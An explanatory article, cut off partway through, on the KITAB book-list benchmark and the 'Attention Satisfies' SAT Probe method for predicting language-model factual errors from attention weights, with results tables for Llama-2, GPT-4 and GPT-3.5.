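# The KITAB benchmark and constraint-satisfaction research on factual errors in language models

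## Treating a factual question as a set of conditions

KITAB tests how well large language models handle requests like "list all the books by Toni Morrison that first came out between 1970 and 1980". A group led from Microsoft Research released it in October 2023. The month before, several of the same people had posted a paper on what happens inside a model when it gets a fact wrong. Both papers treat a factual question as a set of conditions, which they call constraints, and an answer is wrong if it breaks any of them.

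Two papers from 2023 share five authors. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, September 2023) studied Llama-2, a family of models whose parameters Meta had released, so researchers could inspect their computation. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, October 2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which outsiders could only query. Mert Yuksekgonul was at Stanford, Varun Chandrasekaran was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Erik Jones, who worked only on the first paper, was at UC Berkeley. The other authors, including Marah Abdin and Besmira Nushi, were at Microsoft Research.

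The KITAB benchmark and the constraint-satisfaction research both address hallucination, in which a language model writes false statements as fluently as true ones. An invented book title, for example, looks just like a real one. One way to detect hallucinations is to ask the model further questions, or have a second model do so, without examining the first model's internals. Yuksekgonul and colleagues pointed out that this takes several runs per answer and can produce contradictory results, since a model may give an answer and then call it wrong when asked. The alternative is to examine the model's internals, which requires some terminology.

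### What happens inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2 model and 80 in the largest. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding two things to it:

new vector = old vector + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

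The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. Only the attention part moves information between tokens. It has several parallel attention heads, 32 per layer in the smallest Llama-2 and 64 in the largest. To update a token, a head compares the token's vector with those of all the tokens up to that point and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then mixes transformed versions of those vectors in proportion to the weights. If the weight on "Jordan" is 0.6, its transformed vector makes up 60% of the mixture.

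After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. So attention has to carry any information the answer depends on from the words of the question to that last position.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, walks through an idealized example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there combine the two names into a representation of one person and add facts about him, such as that he plays basketball. Another head carries those facts to "plays", the last position, and the model outputs "basketball".

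Nothing in that prompt mentions basketball. The association comes from the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. What a model can state from these parameters is called its parametric knowledge. A model can also answer from a document or search result placed in the prompt. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that includes many about little-known people and things. Supplying a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph helped a great deal on obscure subjects, but it could make a large model worse on famous ones because the paragraph was sometimes misleading.

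### What researchers believed by mid-2023

The usual account was that feed-forward layers store facts and attention carries them to the point of output. Much of the evidence came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded every internal state. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which tends to make the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If that alone brings back "Seattle", the state matters for recalling the fact.

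Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 points. When the team restored only the feed-forward output at that token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for the attention output. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers store the fact and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

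In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through GPT-2 and GPT-J when they recall a fact. Blocking the prompt's last token from attending to the subject's name across a band of middle or upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by as much as 60%. In their account, early feed-forward layers add attributes to the subject's last token, the relation (such as "is owned by") moves to the final position, and attention heads then extract the attribute that fits. These roles are less separate than the usual summary suggests, because the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters.

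Later research supports this account in part. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same early feed-forward pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more. The models they feature are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, still start from the premise that factual knowledge resides in the feed-forward layers.

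This research mostly left out wrong answers. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model, and the method of Meng and colleagues requires a first run in which the model gets the fact right. A later study of how a model recalls athletes' sports, by the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half its probability on the correct sport. The team noted that this kind of filtering can include lucky guesses along with real recall, because a model that guesses at random among three sports will be right a third of the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set out to learn whether a model's internal mechanisms behave differently when its answer is false, which was still largely unknown.

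Common factual benchmarks asked for one short answer, such as the capital of Ukraine. Abdin and colleagues, who created KITAB, argued that many of these benchmarks had saturated, meaning that top models scored too high to be distinguished. Some had also leaked into training data. The team cites a report that GPT-4 could reproduce questions from the reading test SQuAD 2.0 word for word.

The high scores behind the saturation claim may partly reflect the choice of questions, since common question sets lean heavily on famous subjects. Mallen and colleagues had tested GPT-3, which was older than the models KITAB tested, on PopQA, another set of short-answer questions. They measured 35% accuracy, and only 19% for its strongest version on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. The other argument for KITAB seems stronger. Almost nobody had tested models on questions that set several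 conditions and have a long list as the answer.

### The definition

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to describe a model's answers in more detail than "right" or "wrong". Those labels don't distinguish questions a model barely gets right from easy ones, or show which part of a question caused the trouble. The researchers borrowed the idea of a constraint satisfaction problem, such as timetabling, from computer science. A solution to such a problem is anything that meets every constraint on a list.

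"Attention Satisfies" defines a factual query as a set of pairs (C₁, V₁), …, (C_K, V_K). Each C_k is the string of tokens in the question that names the constraining entity. Each V_k is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. An answer Y is a factual error if V_k(Y) = 0 for at least one k, and correct otherwise.

One of the paper's single-constraint questions is "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in." Here K = 1, and C₁ is the tokens of "Michael Jordan". V₁ returns 1 if the answer begins with "1963" and 0 otherwise. Because "February 1963" would fail this check, the researchers included the opening of the reply, "The player was born in", in the prompt to make a bare year the natural continuation. The facts in the earlier recall studies, each with a subject, a relation and an object, all fit this one-constraint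 form.

A two-constraint question from the same paper asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway "published during 1923-1939". Now C₁ is "Ernest Hemingway" and C₂ is the range of years, and four possible answers come out like this:

| Answer | V₁ (by Hemingway) | V₂ (1923–1939) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) | 1 | 1 | correct |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) | 1 | 0 | error |
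| *The Great Gatsby* (Fitzgerald, 1925) | 0 | 1 | error |
| an invented title | 0 | 0 | error |

The last three rows fail in different ways, but an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. A method that predicts each V_k separately can identify which condition an answer fails. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built such a method, SAT Probe, which makes its predictions from attention weights.

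The verifiers for questions like this one are imperfect. The team looked up the title in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, works and places, and scored both constraints 0 if they found no such book. If they found one, they retrieved its authors and date and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these matched the question, so GPT-3.5's mistakes can affect how another model's answers are graded.

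### Popularity and constrainedness

The framing also suggests why some questions are harder than others. One reason is popularity, or how well known the entity in the question is. Both papers measure it by the number of site links on the entity's Wikidata page, which are mostly links to articles about it in different language editions of Wikipedia. This number is a proxy for how often the entity occurs in the training data, which developers seldom release and which is hard to search for complex facts even when they do. Among basketball players, Kimmo Muurinen has fewer than 10 site links, Stephen Curry between 60 and 70, and Michael Jordan more than 90. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked the Llama-2 models for players' years of birth, accuracy rose with the number of site links, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on the less famous players.

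The number of site links is a rough measure of training frequency. The singer R. Kelly appears in the paper's sample of basketball players with 80 to 90 links, ahead of Curry, and presumably few of those links relate to basketball. Mallen and colleagues had used Wikipedia page views for the same purpose, but Abdin and colleagues decided against them because they vary by season. Both papers hypothesize that site links track training frequency, but neither tests this directly.

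The second measure is constrainedness, meaning how few candidate answers satisfy the question. The two papers use the word for different quantities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count solutions. For a word that starts with "e" and ends with "t", they count the English words that qualify, so a lower number means a more constrained question. Abdin and colleagues use a share:

κ = 1 − S/N

where N is the number of books by the author and S is the number of those that also meet the other constraints. A higher κ means a more constrained question.

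Suppose a novelist has written 20 books, 5 of them in the 1990s. A request for the 1990s books has S = 5 and N = 20, so κ = 0.75. If a second novelist has written only 5 books, all in the 1990s, the same request gives κ = 0. The first paper's count treats the two requests as equally constrained because each has five solutions. KITAB's measure separates them, which seems right for a test of filtering, since the first request requires leaving out 15 books and the second requires leaving out none. But κ does not reflect the length of the answer. A writer with 200 books, 50 of them from the 1990s, also gives κ = 0.75, though that answer is ten times as long as the first novelist's.

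KITAB's measure also depends on what counts as a candidate. It divides by the number of books the author wrote, so the author is not counted as a constraint. If the candidates were all books ever written, even a request for everything by one author would have a κ close to 1. Abdin and colleagues concede that the right choice of N is not obvious.

Both papers cite *The Constrainedness of Search* (Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues, 1996) for the concept, but they use it differently. The 1996 parameter describes a whole class of combinatorial problems and indicates whether they are likely to have a solution. These problems are hard for search programs when they have a moderate number of constraints. With few constraints a solution is easy to find, and with a great many the program can quickly rule everything out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a simpler pattern for language models, which made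 more errors on their word puzzles when there were fewer solutions.

### What the framing leaves out

Both papers deal only with conjunctions, questions in which every condition must hold. Someone who asks for a novel by Morrison or Hemingway sets two conditions but needs only one met, so the rule that a single 0 makes an error would reject good answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the definition could extend to other logical operations, but they do not show how. They also assume that someone has already marked which tokens state each constraint. Marking them is easy when researchers write the questions from a template, but much harder when people type their own questions into a chatbot.

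Each condition also needs a verifier, meaning a way to check whether an answer meets it. Birth years, authors and first letters can be checked this way. There is no verifier for a request to explain why Morrison's novels matter, or for most other open-ended writing, even though such text can contain many false statements.

The definition also doesn't cover omissions. Morrison published *The Bluest Eye*, *Sula* and *Song of Solomon* between 1970 and 1980. A model that lists only *Sula* has broken no constraint, so by the formal definition it has made no factual error. That is still a bad answer to a request that begins "list all", so KITAB scores missing titles separately.

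## Predicting errors from attention: "Attention Satisfies", September 2023

If attention carries facts from the question to the point of output, a model's attention weights might look different when it gets a fact wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They found wrong answers tend to come with weak attention to the words that state a constraint. SAT Probe builds on this pattern.

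### The questions and the grading

The first version of the paper described 11 datasets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ten in the revised version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Together, the ten datasets contain 44,233 prompts. Seven have one constraint per question, and three have two.

| Dataset | What the answer must match | Prompts | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 70B |
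|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | year of birth | 13,631 | 18% | 66% |
| Movies | director | 12,197 | 58% | 86% |
| Football (soccer) teams | year of founding | 8,825 | 13% | 38% |
| Songs | performer | 2,813 | 22% | 44% |
| Citizenship | a person's country | 958 | 63% | 69% |
| Mother tongue | a person's first language | 919 | 48% | 46% |
| Headquarters | an organization's location | 756 | 61% | 66% |
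| Books | author and range of years | 1,492 | 13% | 17% |
| Words | first letter and last letter | 1,352 | 29% | 36% |
| Nobel winners | Nobel Prize and city of birth | 1,290 | 12% | 21% |

The team built the four largest datasets from Wikidata, and these hold 85% of the prompts. For basketball, they left out anyone with fewer than five site links, both because such people often turned out not to be professional players and to avoid subjects so obscure that the models would almost never succeed. The citizenship, mother tongue and headquarters questions come from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues released with their work on locating facts. Each two-constraint question appears twice, once with the constraints in each order.

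Like the birth-year prompt, many of the other prompts include the start of the reply. The Nobel prompt, for example, asks whether there is a laureate born in a certain city and then begins the answer with "Yes, the person's name is". This pushes the model to name someone even if it would otherwise have replied "I don't know". Some of the errors in these datasets might therefore not occur in ordinary use.

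All the single-constraint questions use exact match, the same check as the question about Michael Jordan's birth year. A director's name with an added middle name would fail it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that this can add noise to the results, and they chose questions whose answers leave little room for variation, such as years.

For the book and Nobel questions, which can have several right answers, the team used Wikidata and GPT-3.5 to check answers. Microsoft's *mechanistic error probe*, the code released with the paper, searches for a book by its exact English title, so a real book given under a slightly different title would fail both constraints. For the word puzzles, the code checks only the first and last letters, so an invented word can pass.

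### Attention and correct answers

Before building a predictor, the researchers looked at how attention relates to accuracy. They measured the attention contribution from the constraint's tokens to the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. This contribution is a vector, and its length indicates how much the constraint's tokens add to the last token's vector. They added up these lengths across all layers for each basketball question and sorted the questions into five equal groups. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report the following accuracy for each group:

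| Attention to the player's name | Accuracy, 13B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 6% | 31% |
| Second fifth | 7% | 48% |
| Middle fifth | 9% | 73% |
| Fourth fifth | 23% | 88% |
| Highest fifth | 65% | 91% |

Accuracy rises with attention in both models. The researchers point out that more attention could instead have accompanied hallucination. Even in the highest fifth by attention, the 13B model gets 35% of the birth years wrong and the 70B model gets 9% wrong, so weak attention cannot account for every error.

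Attention also correlates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. The 70B model's 25 most confident answers were all correct and showed strong attention to the player's name, while its 25 least confident answers were all wrong and showed weak attention.

The team then divided each model's attention by its own maximum and compared pairs of models on the same questions. Both models usually succeeded when attention was relatively high in both, and usually failed when it was low in both. When only the larger model succeeded, its attention to the name tended to be higher than the smaller model's. This suggests that part of the gain from size is associated with stronger attention to the constraint.

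Popularity could explain some of this pattern, since the models are much more accurate on famous players. The 7B model gets 11% of birth years right for players with at most 10 site links and 90% for those with more than 40. The researchers checked whether attention weights alone could predict a player's number of site links. They fitted a linear regression on half of a sample of 4,022 players and tested it on the other half. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual numbers was between 0.65 and 0.67 for all three models, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. The sample included only players with at least 15 site links, because the team found less meaningful signal below that, so the result may not hold for the more obscure 70% of the dataset.

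These experiments do not show that weak attention causes errors. A model that has stored little about an obscure player might attend weakly to the name and also get the birth year wrong, without the weak attention causing the error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave it to future work to test this by changing the attention and seeing whether the answer changes. They also did not examine the feed-forward layers, which they say may contain relevant signals too.

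### How SAT Probe works

A reliable pattern is enough for prediction, even without a causal link. SAT Probe is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It uses attention weights as inputs to estimate the probability that the answer will meet a given constraint.

The first step is to mark the tokens in the prompt that state the constraint, which the question templates make easy. The model then processes the prompt, and for each attention head in each layer, SAT Probe takes the weights from the last token of the prompt to the constraint's tokens and keeps only the largest. Taking the maximum avoids having to decide in advance which part of a name is important. The most important token is not always the last one, although earlier work had suggested it was. For the player Kelly Oubre Jr., the 7B model's attention falls mostly on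 "Oubre", with very little on "Jr".

This gives one number per head. For the 7B model, that makes 32 layers × 32 heads = 1,024 inputs. The 13B model gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 inputs and the 70B model 80 × 64 = 5,120. If A is the list of these numbers for one constraint, the predicted probability is

P(constraint met) = σ(w · A + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w contains one coefficient per head, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. SAT Probe needs labelled data to learn w and b, namely questions whose answers the team has already graded. The team also used L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Without some regularization, the regression could fit chance patterns in the training data, because the 70B model supplies 5,120 inputs while the headquarters dataset has only 756 prompts.

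When a question has several constraints, SAT Probe estimates a probability for each one and multiplies them.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a model has only three heads, and the question asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway from 1923 to 1939. The attention weights on the author's name might look like this:

| Head | "Ernest" | "Hem" | "ingway" | Largest weight | Coefficient | Largest weight × coefficient |
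|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 2.5. With b = −1, the total is 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. So SAT Probe predicts an 82% chance that the book will be by Hemingway. Suppose the same calculation for the range of years, with its own coefficients, gives a total of −0.8. Then σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31, and the predicted chance that the answer meets both constraints is 0.82 × 0.31 ≈ 0.25. The likely problem is the date. (The real method also rescales each input before the regression, which this example leaves out.)

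Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the constraints are independent once the attention weights are known, which is doubtful because an invented title, for example, fails both. If each constraint had an 80% chance of being met and they always failed together, the chance of meeting both would be 80%, but the product would be 64%. This matters less for ranking answers by reliability, which is how the team mainly evaluated SAT Probe.

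### Comparing SAT Probe with confidence

The obvious rival is the model's confidence, which comes with the answer and needs no labelled data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two by AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also tested a combined predictor, which adds confidence as one more input to the logistic regression. For each dataset, they trained on one part of the questions, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The 70B model's results were:

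| Dataset | SAT Probe | Confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Movies | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Songs | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Books | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Words | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nobel winners | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

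The researchers describe SAT Probe as comparable to confidence, though often marginally worse. Of the 30 comparisons (three models on ten datasets), confidence wins 17, SAT Probe wins 12, and one is a tie. Confidence does better on all four large Wikidata datasets at every model size, so SAT Probe's wins all come from the smaller datasets. Confidence seems the better choice for someone who wants a single score for a simple factual question.

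SAT Probe's best result, on mother tongues, is hard to interpret. Accuracy on these questions is 48% for the 7B model and 46% for both larger ones, so a tenfold increase in size brings no improvement. Larger models would be expected to do better if the errors came from missing knowledge. Some errors might instead come from the prompt's wording or the strict grading, and the regression may have learned to detect those cases. The paper does not explain this.

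The team also compared SAT Probe with popularity on the Wikidata datasets. SAT Probe does clearly better on most of them, which suggests that attention reflects more than how famous an entity is. For the 70B model, it scores 0.73 on movies, against 0.55 for popularity. Football teams are the exception, at 0.77 against 0.76.

Combining attention with confidence usually works best because the two make different mistakes. Sometimes a model is very confident in a wrong answer even though it puts almost no attention on the constraint, and in other cases confidence is the better guide. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the two predictors disagree more as models get larger. The benefit of combining them varies a lot. For the 70B model, adding attention to confidence raises the AUROC on words from 0.66 to 0.80 but makes no difference on basketball players or songs. On citizenship, the combined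 predictor scores 0.70, well below SAT Probe's 0.78. Confidence alone is only slightly better than guessing on citizenship, so it may have added more noise than information.

Even a predictor with a high AUROC can rate many wrong answers as reliable. "Attention Satisfies" measured the error rate among the fifth of answers that each predictor rated most reliable. On basketball questions, where the 70B model is wrong 34% of the time, the error rate in that top fifth was 6% for SAT Probe and 1% for confidence. On books, SAT Probe has a higher AUROC, 0.84, yet 55% of its top-rated answers were wrong. The model gets so few of the book questions right that even a good ranking leaves many errors near the top.

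### A verdict on each constraint

Confidence is one number for the whole answer, so it cannot indicate which constraint the answer is likely to break. SAT Probe gives a separate prediction for each. For the 70B model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset | Constraint | How often the model meets it | SAT Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | author | 32% | 0.85 |
| Books | range of years | 16% | 0.82 |
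| Words | first letter | 85% | 0.88 |
| Words | last letter | 32% | 0.75 |
| Nobel winners | won a Nobel Prize | 74% | 0.60 |
| Nobel winners | city of birth | 16% | 0.72 |

Measuring accuracy on each constraint separately shows where the model fails, which the overall accuracies of 36% and 21% do not. The model usually gets a word's first letter right but its last letter wrong, and it usually names a real Nobel laureate but one from the wrong city. SAT Probe can often predict which constraint will fail, but it is only slightly better than guessing at predicting whether the person named won a Nobel Prize.

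SAT Probe makes a separate prediction for each constraint, which is probably the best reason to use it instead of confidence. A system could warn a reader that the author given in an answer is probably right but the date is doubtful, or look up only the date. "Attention Satisfies" also suggests using SAT Probe to find which of several instructions a model has failed to follow. The paper leaves confidence out of the comparison on individual constraints because confidence is a single number for the whole answer. It could still have measured how well that number predicts each kind of failure, and without this measurement it is unclear how much SAT Probe adds.

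### Stopping early

Attention weights become available layer by layer, so SAT Probe can make a prediction before the model has finished its computation. The researchers tested this on the seven single-constraint datasets by giving the regression only the weights up to a certain layer.

For the 7B and 13B models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that they could predict errors using only about the first half of the layers, with little or no loss in AUROC on most datasets. Stopping there would save about 50% of the computing time on questions the model is going to get wrong. A system could then decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model. For the 70B model, the later layers were more useful, and stopping early made the error predictions slightly worse.

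The saving applies only when the system stops an answer, and some of the answers it stops would have been correct. The number depends on where the operator sets the threshold. For example, if the system stopped only the lowest-rated fifth of the 70B model's basketball answers, 27% of them would have been correct, even if the ratings used attention weights from every layer.

### One probe for several kinds of question

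A chatbot can receive questions about anything, so training a separate probe for every kind of question is impractical. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained one probe on a mixture of half of each of the seven single-constraint datasets and tested it on the other halves. They describe the change in performance as minor and take the result as a sign that a general error detector may be possible.

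"Minor" is a fair description for the 7B model, where the AUROC falls by at most 0.03 on any dataset. At 70B the losses are larger:

| Dataset | Separate probes | One shared probe | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Movies | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Football teams | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Songs | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.71 | not available |
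| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.96 | not available |
| Headquarters | 0.74 | 0.66 | not available |

The shared probe loses 0.06 on average and 0.10 on songs. The researchers write that it remains better than popularity, but on football teams it scores 0.71 against popularity's 0.76. The 70B model is the most capable of the three, so these losses suggest the method may work less well on stronger models.

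The test was also easy because the shared probe had trained on other examples of every kind of question in it, including hundreds or thousands with the same wording. A general detector would have to work on kinds of question it had not trained on. The team could have checked this by training on six of the datasets and testing on the seventh, but the paper reports no such experiment.

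## KITAB and the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, October 2023

SAT Probe needs attention weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but KITAB needs only the book lists these models produce. A list can include titles the author didn't write, include books by the author that break another condition, or leave out books that qualify. Abdin and colleagues measured each kind of error separately.

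### Building the dataset

The team drew 20,000 writers at random from Wikidata. They dropped anyone born before 1850 and anyone with fewer than 10 or more than 300 works linked to their entry, which left 1,505. They then looked up each name and birth year in Open Library, an online catalogue run by the Internet Archive, and kept the 599 writers with at least five books there. They also added 12 well-known authors, handpicked to help check the data, for a total of 611.

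Open Library often has several records for the same book, so the data needed a lot of cleaning. The team kept only English titles, removed books with more than two authors (mostly anthologies), and checked authors and dates against Wikidata. They merged two titles if one contained the other or if they were at least 80% alike, ignoring capitals, punctuation and an opening "The" or "A". A merged book keeps its earliest date and all its title variants. Some records of *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid* leave out the subtitle, for example, so the book can count as ending in "d" or "h".

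Every query names an author and adds one or two constraints on the books. The 8,239 queries with one book constraint break down as follows, where κ is the constrainedness measure, the share of the author's books that do not qualify:

| Constraint on the book | Queries | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| Title starts with a given letter | 598 | 0.90 |
| Title ends with a given letter | 482 | 0.89 |
| Title has a given number of words | 1,672 | 0.53 |
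| Title contains a human name | 611 | 0.77 |
| Title contains no human name | 611 | 0.23 |
| Title contains a city name | 611 | 0.92 |
| Title contains no city name | 611 | 0.08 |
| First published in a given range of years | 3,043 | 0.80 |

About 8% of these queries have no valid answer. For example, the team might ask for titles starting with a letter that none of the author's titles start with. Another 4,750 queries have two book constraints, and fewer than 1% of those have no valid answer.

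The researchers used GPT-4 together with a Microsoft language service to find human names in titles, so GPT-4 helped produce the answer key for some of the questions it was tested on.

The books come from public catalogues and software checks the constraints, so anyone can rerun the process on new authors without labelling answers by hand. Abdin and colleagues released the method partly so that others can replace the questions if they leak into training data, although a model could still have been trained on the catalogue records.

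### Five ways of asking

The team tested the models under five conditions:

- **All-books:** the prompt asks for every book by the author, with no other constraint.
- **No-context:** the model has to list the books that meet the constraints from memory.
- **With-context:** the prompt includes KITAB's full list of the author's books, with publication dates, and the model selects from it. This imitates a search-assisted system whose search found everything.
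- **Self-context:** the model first writes its own list of the author's books, then selects from that.
- **Single-item:** the prompt includes one title, and the model decides whether it meets the constraint. The team used 400 titles, half of which did, so guessing would score about 50%.

In every condition except all-books, the prompt also requires a one- or two-sentence reason before each title. This is a basic form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

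### Scoring a list

The scoring program compares each title in the model's answer with the author's books in KITAB. A title matches a book if one contains the other or if the two are at least 80% alike, and the program merges repeats of the same book. It then calculates three shares of the answer:

- **Irrelevant:** titles that match none of the author's books. They may be invented, or they may be real books by someone else.
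- **Satisfied:** titles by the author that meet the book constraints.
- **Unsatisfied:** titles by the author that break at least one book constraint.

These shares add up to 1. Completeness is the share of all correct books that appear in the model's answer. An answer is all-correct if it includes every correct book and nothing else.

One of the paper's examples asks for books by Gabriel García Márquez whose titles end in "a". KITAB lists 31 titles for him, and two of them qualify: *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*. So κ = 1 − 2/31 ≈ 0.94. GPT-4 had the full list in its prompt, but it answered with *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*. Its scores are:

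- irrelevant = 0/2 = 0, because he wrote both books
- satisfied = 0/2 = 0
- unsatisfied = 2/2 = 1
- completeness = 0/2 = 0

Suppose GPT-4 had instead listed *Love in the Time of Cholera*, *In Evil Hour* and an invented title. The three shares would each be 1/3, and completeness would be 1/2. Neither answer is all-correct, but the second is more useful.

The same example shows that some noise remains in the data. García Márquez's list includes both "100 Years of Solitude" and "One hundred years of solitude", which the duplicate check missed because the two titles are less than 80% similar.

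Abdin and colleagues meant the scoring to be lenient. For example, KITAB lists a book called "Demon" for Johnston McCulley, the creator of Zorro, so the matching rule would count any invented title containing that word as his.

The team also accepted titles one word longer or shorter than a query specified, but this seems to have made part of the test harder. Another example query in the paper is for four-word titles by Michael Scott. The answer key has 17 titles, including "A Celtic odyssey" (three words) and "Irish folk and fairy tales" (five). Only six have exactly four words as printed. A model that followed the instruction would list only those six, so it would score 6/17, or 35%, on completeness, and its answer could not be all-correct. If the other answer keys work the same way, this would help explain why GPT-4's all-correct rate on word-count queries is only 2% even when it is given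 the book list.

### Overall results

On queries with one book constraint, Abdin and colleagues report these averages for GPT-4:

| GPT-4 | No-context | Self-context | With-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| Satisfied | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Unsatisfied | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Completeness | 24% | 26% | 70% |
| All-correct | 8% | 8% | 31% |

When GPT-4 answered from memory, about half the titles it listed were right, and it found about a quarter of the books it should have. Nushi said in *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*, a talk for Microsoft Research, that KITAB showed models satisfy user constraints "only in 50 percent of the cases". That figure matches the share of listed titles that were right, but it is easy to mistake for the share of queries answered fully correctly, which was only 8% for GPT-4.

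Missing knowledge is probably the main cause of the low completeness, though the limit on answer length could also contribute. In the no-context condition, the team allowed 400 tokens, enough for perhaps ten titles with a reason for each. In the self-context condition, the limit was 3,000 tokens, but completeness was only two points higher.

GPT-3.5 usually did worse. Its completeness was 16% from memory and 47% with the book list, and its all-correct rates were 7% and 15%. The researchers write that GPT-4 improves on every score, but in their own results, 26% of the titles GPT-4 listed from memory were irrelevant, compared with 20% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 more often listed real books by the author that broke the constraint.

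### Does the book list help?

According to the paper's abstract, providing the author's books in the with-context condition reduces irrelevant titles but is "not helpful for satisfying constraints", which the team takes as a sign of "fundamental barriers". Abdin and colleagues kept this wording in the version published at ICLR in 2024.

The small fall in GPT-4's unsatisfied titles, from 24% to 21% of the output, is misleading support for the claim because the irrelevant titles disappear at the same time. Without the list, 75% of GPT-4's titles are by the author, and 24/75, or about 32%, of those break the constraint. With the list, nearly all the titles are by the author and about 21% break it. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives a fall from 45% to 32%.

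So the list does help on average, but the benefit depends heavily on the type of constraint. These are the shares of GPT-4's titles by the right author that break the constraint, calculated from the paper's averages:

| Constraint | No-context | With-context |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 15% | 20% |
| Last letter | 70% | 69% |
| Number of words | 22% | 37% |
| Human name | 36% | 15% |
| No human name | 15% | 10% |
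| City name | 13% | 34% |
| No city name | 8% | 7% |
| Publication year | 42% | 10% |

Publication year accounts for the whole improvement. Across the other seven types, weighted by their number of queries, the share goes up slightly, from about 24% to 28%. This makes sense because the list in the prompt includes publication dates, so the model only has to compare numbers instead of recalling when each book came out. A constraint on letters or words can be checked from the title alone.

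Some of the gain on dates may also come from errors in KITAB. It dates *The Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, although García Márquez published it in 1975. More than half of the 39 titles by McCulley, who died in 1958, are dated 2000 or later. A model that uses the true date of such a book would lose points, whereas a model given the list has the same wrong date as the scoring program.

The abstract's claim is therefore roughly right for constraints on the wording of a title and wrong for dates. "Not helpful" also understates how much the list helps someone who wants an answer, since completeness nearly triples. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because GPT-4 finds many more of the right books with the list, and a longer answer has more chances to include a wrong title.

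### First letters and last letters

GPT-4 is much better at finding titles that start with a given letter than titles that end with one:

| GPT-4 | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, no-context | 50% | 23% |
| Satisfied, with-context | 79% | 31% |
| All-correct, with-context | 47% | 6% |
| Accuracy on a single title | 96% | 80% |

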